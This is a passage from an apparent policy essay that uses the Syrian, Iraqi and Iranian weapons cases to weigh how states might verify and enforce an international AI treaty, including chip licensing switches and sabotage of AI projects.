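The Syrian government broke the agreement. In April 2017 its aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base they had flown from. After another chemical attack in April 2018, at Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites. The Security Council had not authorised either operation, and in February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. The strikes punished the use of chemical weapons but did not reveal where the government kept its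 remaining ones.

Some of the hidden weapons came to light only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reported that the OPCW and the interim authorities had uncovered an undeclared cache. The new government began destroying such material with the OPCW's help in September 2026, according to Massoud's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) called it the first such work since 2014. On 24 November the head of the OPCW commended Syria's cooperation, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), written for the Syrian state news agency.

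A threat of force therefore helped bring about the agreement, but neither inspections nor air strikes made the old government comply fully. The world lived with the remaining weapons for more than a decade, though Syrians suffered from them. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the world could not tolerate a similar gap in compliance with an AI treaty.

### Switches that states accept in advance

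Both sides of the compliance debate cite a treaty on oil pollution that suggests another approach. From 1954, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they could rarely check whether captains obeyed. In 1978 they began requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and nearly every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the rule being easy to check. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day.

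Designers could build an AI limit into chips in a similar way. A chip would work only while it held a valid licence, a coded message that a treaty body renewed at intervals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design by an engineer named Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, so anyone trying to bypass the licence check would have to get past a great many of them. If someone smuggled the chips into a forbidden country, the treaty body could disable them by withholding the next licence, without breaking into anything.

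Rivals could use such licences to shut down each other's chips, but they would have to agree on who controlled the licences. If every renewal needed both American and Chinese approval, either government could shut down the other's chips by withholding its approval. If a shutdown needed both approvals, a government that broke the agreement could refuse and keep its chips running. Several governments could share control so that no single one decided, but nobody has yet designed such a system in detail.

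Licences would have to be short, because at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours. A monthly licence would leave time for about 250 forbidden runs. The treaty body could instead license a fixed amount of computation, but answering customers' questions also uses up operations, so inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

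Manufacturers would have to protect the mechanism against tampering when they made the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be difficult to design one that can resist a determined state. Older chips would lack the mechanism. Another proposal would slow the connections between chips outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte per second, so that nobody could combine them into a large cluster. Chips with this limit don't exist yet. Until they do, states could unplug chips and let inspectors confirm this with cameras or by measuring the site's power use.

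Rivals could also put their largest data centres in a third country that both trusted, whose government would cut the power if either broke the treaty. This would need no new chips. But the host would gain leverage over both countries, and either might bribe or threaten it. A data centre's owner could also copy a trained model home before the power went off, since a model is only a large file.

Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly to mean everything governments would need to halt AI development together. They ask how states could move towards this from a world of mutual threats, and suggest that what rivals learn by watching each other's projects could later help them verify a halt.

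A government might refuse any of these arrangements because the same chips could run its banks and hospitals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this kind of leverage as the main obstacle, ahead of the technical ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, which the company denied. A switch would also attract thieves, since anyone who stole the keys might be able to disable data centres across the world.

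A government that accepted the switches could still keep older chips in reserve or make new ones without the mechanism. Licences would not affect a project that used those chips. The other members could impose sanctions, which in Miller's study did not halt programmes already under way, or consider using force, which they had left out of the treaty.

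## Does authorisation win support? Iraq from 1991 to 2003

A government that wants to use force against a state that has broken an agreement can ask the Security Council for permission or go ahead without it. One practical reason to ask is that other governments may then be more willing to help. Iraq is the best test of this because the United States led two wars against the same Iraqi government. The Council authorised the 1991 war, which freed Kuwait. Most of its members refused to back the 2003 invasion, although the United States and Britain said they were enforcing the Council's own disarmament terms.

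### The war over Kuwait and the terms of the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council demanded its withdrawal the same day in Resolution 660, and imposed sanctions four days later. On 29 November, *Security Council resolution 678* (1990) gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply. If Iraq did not, states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce Resolution 660 and the resolutions that followed it, and to restore peace in the area. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

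The Council gave wide discretion to the states that would do the fighting. They had to keep it regularly informed, but it didn't command their forces or set an end date for its permission. Twelve years later, the United States and Britain cited that permission to justify invading Iraq.

The American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991. On 3 April, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms for a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. International inspectors would check the declaration, search other sites of their choosing, and see that the weapons were destroyed or removed. The Council would keep its ban on Iraqi exports until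 it agreed that Iraq had done all this.

The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the terms as among the strictest measures of surrender in military history. Iraq's ambassador to the UN called the resolution "very bad", but his government accepted it within days. Iraq accepted its limit after a military defeat, so its case is a poor model for states that would negotiate an AI treaty freely. But the limit itself was fully joint, because the Security Council set it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, the Council adopted 24 resolutions on the subject in 1990 and 1991 and another 39 by 2002.

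### Inspectors, spies and the bombing of 1998

The Council gave most inspection work to a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear material. Over seven years UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a plant where Iraq had made anthrax. Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995, and its officials often blocked or delayed inspections. Even so, inspectors probably eliminated far more weapons than the 1991 air campaign had.

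UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it depended on governments, especially the United States, for experts, equipment and aerial photographs. Its inspectors began to intercept the communications of the Iraqi security services to find out how Iraq concealed weapons. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used this access for their own purposes, in part by hiding eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system. The units that concealed weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information that helped inspectors find a missile could also help a foreign government attack the regime.

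UNSCOM's history supports the worry that governments will hesitate to admit inspectors whose findings could guide an attack. Iraq had its own reasons for obstructing inspectors and accused them of spying long before public evidence emerged, but the accusation turned out to be partly true. Russia and other Security Council members then had good reason to refuse to let UNSCOM return.

Iraq ended its cooperation with the inspectors in the autumn of 1998. The Council's Resolution 1205 condemned this as a flagrant violation but did not mention force. Iraq promised to cooperate again, but on 15 December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that it had not kept the promise. The United States and Britain began bombing the next day, while Council members were still discussing his report. Over four days they hit about a hundred targets, including security headquarters and Republican Guard sites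 as well as missile factories. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London.

British ministers argued that the Council's condemnation had revived the authorisation of 1990, but few other governments accepted this. The bombing also meant that the Council's inspectors, who had left just before it began, did not return for almost four years. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed many of its staff from governments. Russia, China and France still abstained.

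### Fifteen votes for an unclear resolution

President George W. Bush took Iraq back to the UN in September 2002, and after eight weeks of negotiation the Council adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)* on 8 November. The Council decided in the first paragraph that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations. It then gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply", with 30 days to produce a complete declaration of its weapons programmes, and gave inspectors access to any site, including presidential palaces. False statements and a failure to cooperate fully would together count as a further material breach. Any such breach would be reported to the Council "for assessment", and the Council would meet at once "to consider the situation". The Council also reminded Iraq that it had repeatedly warned of "serious consequences".

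All fifteen Council members, including Syria, voted in favour. They could agree partly because the text did not settle what would happen if Iraq failed to comply and the Council then disagreed about the response. The ambassadors explained their votes immediately afterwards, and the record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) shows how differently they understood the text.

| Member | What its ambassador expected after a further breach |
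|---|---|
| United States | The Council would discuss it, but if the Council did not act decisively, any state could still enforce UN resolutions |
| Britain | The Council would discuss it, and force would not be automatic |
| France | The Council would judge how serious the breach was and draw the conclusions |
| Mexico | Force would need the Council's explicit authorisation beforehand |
| Ireland | The Council would decide on any action |
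| Syria | The resolution authorised no state to use force |

The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured his colleagues that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers". Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, hoped nobody would yield to "the temptation of unilateral interpretation". The spying affair also influenced the debate, and Mexico's ambassador welcomed the principle that inspectors must report to the whole Council, not to individual countries.

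UNMOVIC began work in Iraq on 27 November. Iraq's 12,000-page declaration left large stocks of anthrax and nerve agent unexplained. The inspectors found a few empty chemical rockets that Iraq had not declared, and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq started to destroy the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision. On 7 March 2003 UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had recently begun to help more actively but had not given the immediate cooperation the Council had demanded. He thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

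That same day Britain, the United States and Spain circulated a new draft resolution, whose text appears in the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*. Under the draft, Iraq would have lost its final opportunity to comply unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it had cooperated fully. Permanent members usually use the veto to prevent enforcement, but here the United States could have vetoed a finding in Iraq's favour and left it in breach. An AI treaty could use the same rule, keeping a suspected state in breach until the members cleared it. The state's allies could not then block a finding of breach, but one hostile government with a veto could keep an innocent state in breach indefinitely.

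The sponsors needed nine votes and had only four secure, their own three and Bulgaria's. To win more, American officials offered aid and trade benefits to undecided governments, and a leaked memo published by *The Observer* described American eavesdropping on six of their delegations. On 10 March the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that France would veto any resolution leading to war. British ministers blamed him for the draft's failure, but it would have failed even without a veto. The sponsors withdrew it on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

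### Who could say that Iraq had missed its last chance?

The legal case for the war rested on reviving the permission of 1990. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, examined it in his advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March. The argument has five steps:

1. Resolution 678 authorised force to uphold Resolution 660 and later resolutions, as well as to restore peace in the area.
2. The ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 suspended that authority without ending it.
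3. A breach serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire brings the authority back. The United States and Britain had acted on this view in January 1993 and December 1998.
4. In Resolution 1441 the Council found such a breach, gave Iraq one more chance and decided in advance that a failure to cooperate fully would be a further breach.
5. The Council then had only to meet and "consider" the situation. France and Russia had proposed that it should have to "decide", and the sponsors had not accepted this.

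The wording of the ceasefire gives the argument some support, because in it the Council affirmed its earlier resolutions, including the one that had authorised force. But in the last paragraph of Resolution 687 the Council decided "to take such further steps as may be required", which suggests that it meant to enforce the terms itself. The 1990 authorisation had also been for states helping Kuwait, and by 2003 Kuwait had been free for twelve years.

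The dispute over Resolution 1441 centred on the word "assessment". If the Council had to assess a further breach, it presumably had to reach a conclusion. Goldsmith saw that otherwise the Council's role would be a formality, since war could proceed "even if an overwhelming majority of the Council were opposed". But the United States insisted that it would never have accepted a text that required a second resolution, and that the French had known this. Goldsmith found little independent evidence of what the French had known, because most of the negotiations were private.

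Washington and London also disagreed about who could establish that Iraq had breached the ceasefire. American lawyers thought any state could, because they treated a breach as an objective fact. British governments had always held that only the Council could, since it had set the ceasefire terms. Goldsmith told Blair that he knew of no other state that shared the American view. Britain therefore had to show that the Council had already made the necessary finding in November.

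Goldsmith's opinion changed considerably in four months. In November 2002 he told Blair's chief of staff that he was "not at all optimistic" about a war without a second resolution. When the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, summarised Resolution 1441 as telling Iraq to comply or else, Goldsmith replied that the question was who would decide the "or else". In his draft advice of January, he concluded that a further resolution was necessary. He then discussed the negotiations with Straw, Britain's ambassador to the UN and American officials in Washington. By 7 March he thought there was a "reasonable case" that war would be lawful without one, though a court might well disagree. Earlier attorneys general had accepted a reasonable case as sufficient for the 1998 bombing and for Kosovo.

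The chief of the defence staff, Admiral Michael Boyce, wanted a plain yes or no for his forces on whether the war would be lawful, and the government's senior lawyer wanted the same for civil servants. On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that it would be. This depended on strong evidence that Iraq had failed to comply, and he thought the prime minister should judge whether it had. On 14 March his office asked Blair's office to confirm that Blair believed Iraq had failed to comply, and a private secretary replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". The Iraq Inquiry could not establish what specific grounds Blair had relied on, and noted that nobody had mentioned the views of the inspectors, which Goldsmith had called highly significant.

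The public version, Goldsmith's written answer to Parliament on 17 March, was much firmer. As reproduced in The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq*, it based the authority for war on the combined effect of the three resolutions and included none of the counterarguments. The cabinet did not see the longer advice. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned over the decision. The publication of her letter, discussed in Geoffrey Bindman's *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*, added to the pressure on the government to release the full advice.

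Some lawyers still defend Goldsmith. The legal blog Head of Legal argues that Resolution 1441 provided only for the Council to consider the matter further, and cites Iraq's banned missiles as a real breach. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said in 2004 that the war was illegal. No international court has ruled on it. The government's critics have the stronger case on the main point, because the reading that permitted war also allowed two members to act in the Council's name against the wishes of most of the others.

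### The weapons that nobody found

The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up after the invasion, searched the country for more than a year and found a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it saw no credible sign that production had resumed.

On 6 July 2016 Sir John Chilcot, who led the British inquiry into the war, summarised its conclusions in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (Chilcot, 2016). He said that war was not a last resort in March 2003 and that Saddam Hussein posed no imminent threat. Ministers had presented their judgements about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified", and nobody had challenged the flawed intelligence behind them. The inquiry took no view on whether the war was legal, but it concluded that Britain had undermined the Council's authority while claiming to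 uphold it. By July 2009 the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians.

Many members of the Council also suspected that Iraq had weapons. The French government thought Iraq might have a chemical programme but opposed the war because it believed inspections were working. The Council's advantage was that inspectors could test claims in front of it. After the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented satellite images of suspicious activity in February 2003, Blix told the Council that they might show something innocent. The head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Powell later called the presentation a blot on his record.

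The Council's unanimous finding of breach was also correct in its own terms. Iraq had destroyed weapons without inspectors present, so it could not prove that they were gone, and it had obstructed inspections. A state can therefore breach its duty to cooperate even when the danger behind the rule no longer exists. The same thing could easily happen under an AI treaty. A government that trained a forbidden model and then secretly deleted it out of fear could not prove that no copy survived, and its evasive answers would look like those of a government still hiding one.

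### Troops, money and bases

On the face of it, authorisation made an enormous difference to how much help the United States received.

| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Council's decision | Authorised force by twelve votes to two | Sponsors withdrew the draft |
| American troops | About 540,000 | About 250,000 |
| Troops from other countries | Roughly 200,000 | About 47,000, of whom 45,000 were British |
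| Money | Other countries covered about $54 billion of a $61 billion cost | The United States paid nearly all its own costs |
| Arab armies | Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and others sent troops | None joined the invasion |
| Turkey | Let American aircraft attack from its bases | Parliament refused to admit American ground troops |

(The figures for 2003 count only combat forces in the initial invasion. They leave out Kurdish fighters inside Iraq and the small medical and technical teams that about ten other countries sent.)

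Turkey's refusal stopped the Pentagon from sending a division through the country into northern Iraq, as it had planned. Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid, but on 1 March 2003 the motion to allow the deployment fell three votes short in the Turkish parliament. A Council resolution might well have changed so close a vote, though most Turks also opposed the war on other grounds.

But the two wars differed in far more than the Council's decision. In 1990 Iraq had annexed a neighbour and had an army on the Saudi border. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait provided most of the money because the war was for their own defence, and Japan and Germany paid large sums partly because they depended on Gulf oil. In 2003 Iraq had not recently attacked another country. A war that many governments already support is also more likely to get nine votes in the Council, so some of the help in 1991 would have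 come without the resolution. Some votes also had financial consequences. The United States cut off most of its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against Resolution 678.

The months after the invasion offer a cleaner comparison, because the Council changed its position during the same war. In July 2003 India declined an American request for a full division of troops and said it could reconsider if there were an explicit UN mandate. On 16 October the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1511, which authorised a multinational force in Iraq under American command. India and Pakistan still sent no troops, and France, Germany and Russia announced that they would offer no troops and no additional money. South Korea decided within days to send more soldiers. The growing insurgency had made the mission more dangerous in the meantime, but some governments seem to have cited the missing mandate as a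 polite way to refuse.

Authorisation had a clearer effect on people whose help the war required. The admiral wanted a definite legal answer, and British officials had to consider an American request to use bases such as RAF Fairford and Diego Garcia. Foreign Office lawyers advised that Britain would be responsible under international law for any unlawful American action it knowingly assisted. Clare Short, the international development secretary, threatened to resign if the war went ahead without UN authority. She stayed until May, but Robin Cook, the leader of the House of Commons, resigned before the invasion.

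Sabotage of an AI project would need much less help of this kind. A state could carry out a cyber operation without foreign troops and without telling its allies. It might still need an ally's network, base or intelligence, and the ally's ministers and lawyers would ask the same question about complicity. Authorisation would make the largest difference afterwards, if the state wanted others to keep up sanctions or refuse to sell replacement chips.

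### What the Council's approval does to public opinion

Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004) looked beyond Iraq, studying how presidential approval changed after American military disputes between 1945 and 2001. Presidents usually gain a few points when they use force. Chapman and Reiter found that the gain was as much as nine points larger when the Security Council supported the action, while support from regional organisations made no significant difference. The Council seldom endorsed American uses of force in those years, so the estimate depends on a few cases, including Korea and the Gulf War, in which the enemy had plainly invaded a neighbour.

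The Iraq wars suggest a smaller effect. In Gallup's polls, George H. W. Bush's approval rose from 64% to 82% when the bombing began in January 1991, and his son's rose from 58% to 71% in March 2003. The first rise was five points larger, which could easily be due to other differences between the wars. Congress was more willing to support the second war. The Senate authorised the 1991 war by 52 votes to 47, six weeks after the Council had approved it. It authorised the second by 77 to 23 in October 2002, before the Council had adopted even Resolution 1441. The attacks of 11 September 2001 probably account for most of the increase in support.

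Hypothetical poll questions can also exaggerate the effect of authorisation. In a poll in January 2003, about a third of Americans supported an invasion by the United States and its allies alone, and two thirds supported one with UN authorisation. The invasion went ahead without authorisation, and more than 70% of Americans then supported it. People who tell pollsters they would support a war only with UN authorisation may drop that condition once their own soldiers are fighting.

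UN approval seems to have mattered more outside the United States. In most countries polled, fewer than one person in ten supported an invasion without it. Spain's government backed the war although up to 90% of the public opposed it. The opposition leader, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, promised to bring Spanish troops home unless the UN took charge, and brought them back soon after winning the March 2004 election. The Madrid train bombings three days before the vote make it hard to tell why he won, but the lack of a UN mandate clearly made it easier for him to withdraw the troops.

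Researchers disagree about why a Council vote would change anyone's mind. In *Channels of Power*, a 2009 book about American policy towards Iraq, Alexander Thompson argues that going to the Council gives other countries information about the policy. A powerful state that submits its plan to a body with varied members accepts delay and limits, which shows other governments that its aims are restricted. Foreign publics, who know little about the details, can take approval as a sign that the policy will not have terrible consequences. On this account, the first President Bush gained support by accepting the Council's deadline and the limited aim of freeing Kuwait.

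Erik Voeten gives a more political explanation in a 2005 article. He argues that the Council's approval reassures governments that the great powers have agreed on the action, so it will not provoke a wider conflict or go beyond what they can tolerate. He doubts that people defer to the Council because it applies the law well or debates carefully, since it does neither consistently. His explanation would carry over well to AI. If the United States and China jointly approved sabotaging a project in a third country, other governments would have little reason to fear a war between the two.

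Survey experiments test this more directly, because researchers can randomly tell some respondents that the Council has approved a mission and others that it has not. Joseph Grieco and colleagues reported in 2011 that such endorsements mainly swayed Americans who had little confidence in the president and wanted a second opinion. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, in experiments they circulated in 2012, emphasised the commitment a resolution creates more than the information it provides, since governments that vote for one take on an obligation that citizens may want them to honour.

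If commitment matters most, a treaty could have some of the same effect before any crisis, because its members would have promised in advance to support enforcement. But if citizens learn about an operation only afterwards, they have no authorising vote to consider and no promise specific to that target. Respondents in these experiments also usually read about sending troops abroad to stop aggression or killing. Nobody knows whether they would react the same way to the sabotage of a data centre, or to a threat as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

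### How the decision got ahead of the finding

Judged by the four decisions that precede any act of sabotage, joint decision-making on Iraq held up well for a long time. The Council set the limit, and no member disputed it even in 2003. All fifteen members found Iraq in breach in November 2002. Members later disagreed over whether Iraq had then wasted its last chance, and over who was entitled to decide that.

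According to Chilcot, President Bush decided during December 2002 that inspections would not succeed and that the United States would go to war early in 2003. Blair accepted the American timetable at the end of January, two months after the inspectors had returned. The sponsors were therefore asking the Council for a finding to support a decision they had already made, while an army that could not wait through the summer was gathering in Kuwait. Other members could see this, which weakened the case that the Council's verdict still mattered.

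Article XII of the draft AI treaty would allow the same sequence of events, because it lets each member judge the evidence for itself, much as the United States claimed the right to do in 2003. But the treaty's members would have agreed to that rule in advance, which the Security Council's members never did. A numerical limit would also be less open to dispute than a duty to cooperate "fully", though members would still disagree about how serious a partial breach was and whether the offender deserved another chance.

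Diplomats responded to each round of this dispute by wording the next resolution more tightly. Goldsmith told the Iraq Inquiry that, after the 1998 bombing, Council members understood that the United States and Britain might treat a bare finding of breach as permission to attack. They therefore insisted that Resolution 1441 provide for a further Council meeting. This did not prevent the invasion, and when the Council took up Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, Russia and China wanted stronger safeguards. The Council relied on Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force, and stated that any additional measures would require further decisions.

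## Does sabotage stop a programme? Iraq's reactor, Iran and the data centres hit in 2026

Sabotage can enforce a limit only if it delays the forbidden work long enough to matter, whoever authorises it. No government is known to have sabotaged an AI project to uphold a limit on AI, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran. The drone strikes that wrecked data centres in 2026 add some evidence about how quickly a computing company can recover.

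### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would have used the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Begin argued that Israel couldn't wait, because bombing the reactor after it had started up could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

Iraq had joined the NPT, an agreed limit that allowed it to run reactors under inspection, and neither the inspectors nor any other international body had found it in breach. Twelve days after Israel's raid, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Security Council resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

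Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it didn't give up on a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam freed a detained physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, to lead it. He also committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. With the reactor gone, the scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and slower. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after it lost the war over Kuwait.

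Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam had wanted a bomb all along, and that a working reactor might have given him one before he invaded Kuwait. Critics answer that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium and that France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had tried. Nobody can settle what would have happened, but Braut-Hegghammer's evidence shows that the raid slowed Iraq down technically while making Saddam much more determined, and that the work moved from a site inspectors knew about to sites they didn't.

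In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. Syria is not known to have started another. It had relied on North Korean help and had few nuclear scientists, and a civil war began four years later. The contrast with Iraq suggests that an attack is more likely to end a programme when the target can't rebuild without foreign help.

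### Which programmes states attack

Attacks on nuclear programmes are relatively rare, as Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, and governments have considered many more than they have carried out. In a 2010 article, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks that were carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if the other state was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies differed widely.

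None of these factors depends on whether the target broke a rule, so a state that acts alone may attack an enemy's legal programme and tolerate a friend's illegal one. The Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981 was under inspection, while the United States has long accepted Israel's own undeclared nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only programmes in countries without nuclear weapons. From the US point of view, China would meet all three conditions, since the two countries fought in Korea. But China has nuclear weapons, so the findings apply better to a smaller country that built a forbidden AI project.

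### Iran: a common limit with sabotage alongside it

Iran is the most useful case because the Security Council limited its nuclear programme while individual states were sabotaging it. The dispute was about centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions that required Iran to suspend enrichment. Most also imposed sanctions, but none permitted force.

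Iran didn't comply, and went from 164 centrifuges working together in the spring of 2006 to nearly 9,000 installed at Natanz by late 2009. Around that time, the Stuxnet software was damaging some of them by changing their speed, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The nuclear analyst David Albright and two colleagues estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000.

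The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated Stuxnet had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued the next year that IAEA figures showed Iran's capacity to enrich uranium growing over the same period. Both could be partly right, since the programme might have grown faster without the attack. Sanger also reported that Washington had wanted to convince Israel there was an alternative to bombing. If so, Stuxnet may have been more useful for postponing air strikes than for damaging centrifuges.

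In September 2009 Iran admitted that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA that threats of military attack had led it to prepare protected sites. This only partly supports the worry that threats drive programmes underground, because Iran had also hidden Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's programme far more than Stuxnet had. Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and accepted unusually close inspection. In return the other countries lifted many of their sanctions, and the Security Council ended its earlier resolutions. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the United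 States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later.

Sabotage then resumed, and Iran blamed Israel for it. In 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, and assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required more enrichment and restricted inspections. In February 2021 inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops. That April an attack cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. After another attack damaged a workshop at Karaj and the IAEA's cameras there, Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras. Iran kept the IAEA from replacing them for about six months.

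Sabotage wasn't the only cause of these decisions. Iran also wanted to press the United States to lift its sanctions, and it sometimes responded to diplomatic criticism in the same way. After the IAEA's board censured it in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Criticism from a joint body can also provoke a government, though here the inspectors kept their remaining access and could measure the increase.

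### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors keep track of its nuclear material. The same day Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

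The United States joined Israel's attack on Iran on 22 June 2025, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Neither country had asked the Security Council for authorisation. As with Iraq in 2003, an international body had set the limit and found a breach, and a few states decided on their own to enforce the limit. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reminded its board that the agency's member states had declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities to be violations of the UN Charter.

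In 1981 the United States voted to condemn Israel. This time it was one of the attackers and could have vetoed any condemnation, so the lack of one is poor evidence that governments had come to accept such strikes.

Estimates of the damage varied enormously:

- President Trump said that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants.
- An early report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, estimated a delay of a few months.
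- John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.
- Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.
- The Pentagon's spokesman said in July that the programme had lost up to two years.

Some of these people were measuring different things. A large plant takes years to rebuild, but a government that already has uranium enriched to 60% needs only a small hidden one to bring it to weapons grade. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports the conclusion of the Institute for Science and International Security, the think tank Albright heads, that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left no identifiable way to make weapons-grade uranium at the three sites. That conclusion doesn't rule out making it elsewhere.

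| | Centrifuges put out of use | Inspectors afterwards | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 of 9,000 | Went on visiting Natanz | Replaced the machines and added more |
| Deal of 2015 | About 13,000 of 19,000 | Gained access | Kept the limits until 2019, a year after the US left |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Nearly 22,000 | Lost access to the bombed sites | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |

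The strikes disabled the most machines, and did so permanently, whereas Iran could reinstall the centrifuges it had stored under the deal. Sanctions, and perhaps the sabotage before 2015, helped bring Iran to negotiate. But of the sabotage, the deal and the strikes, only the deal left outsiders knowing more about the programme than before.

Outsiders have known much less about Iran's nuclear programme since June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. With further enrichment, that would be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). A few vehicles could carry the uranium. As the strikes started, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect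 its nuclear material and would explain them later.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the situation. Iran later called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats against it continued. The IAEA replied that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

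### The war of 2026

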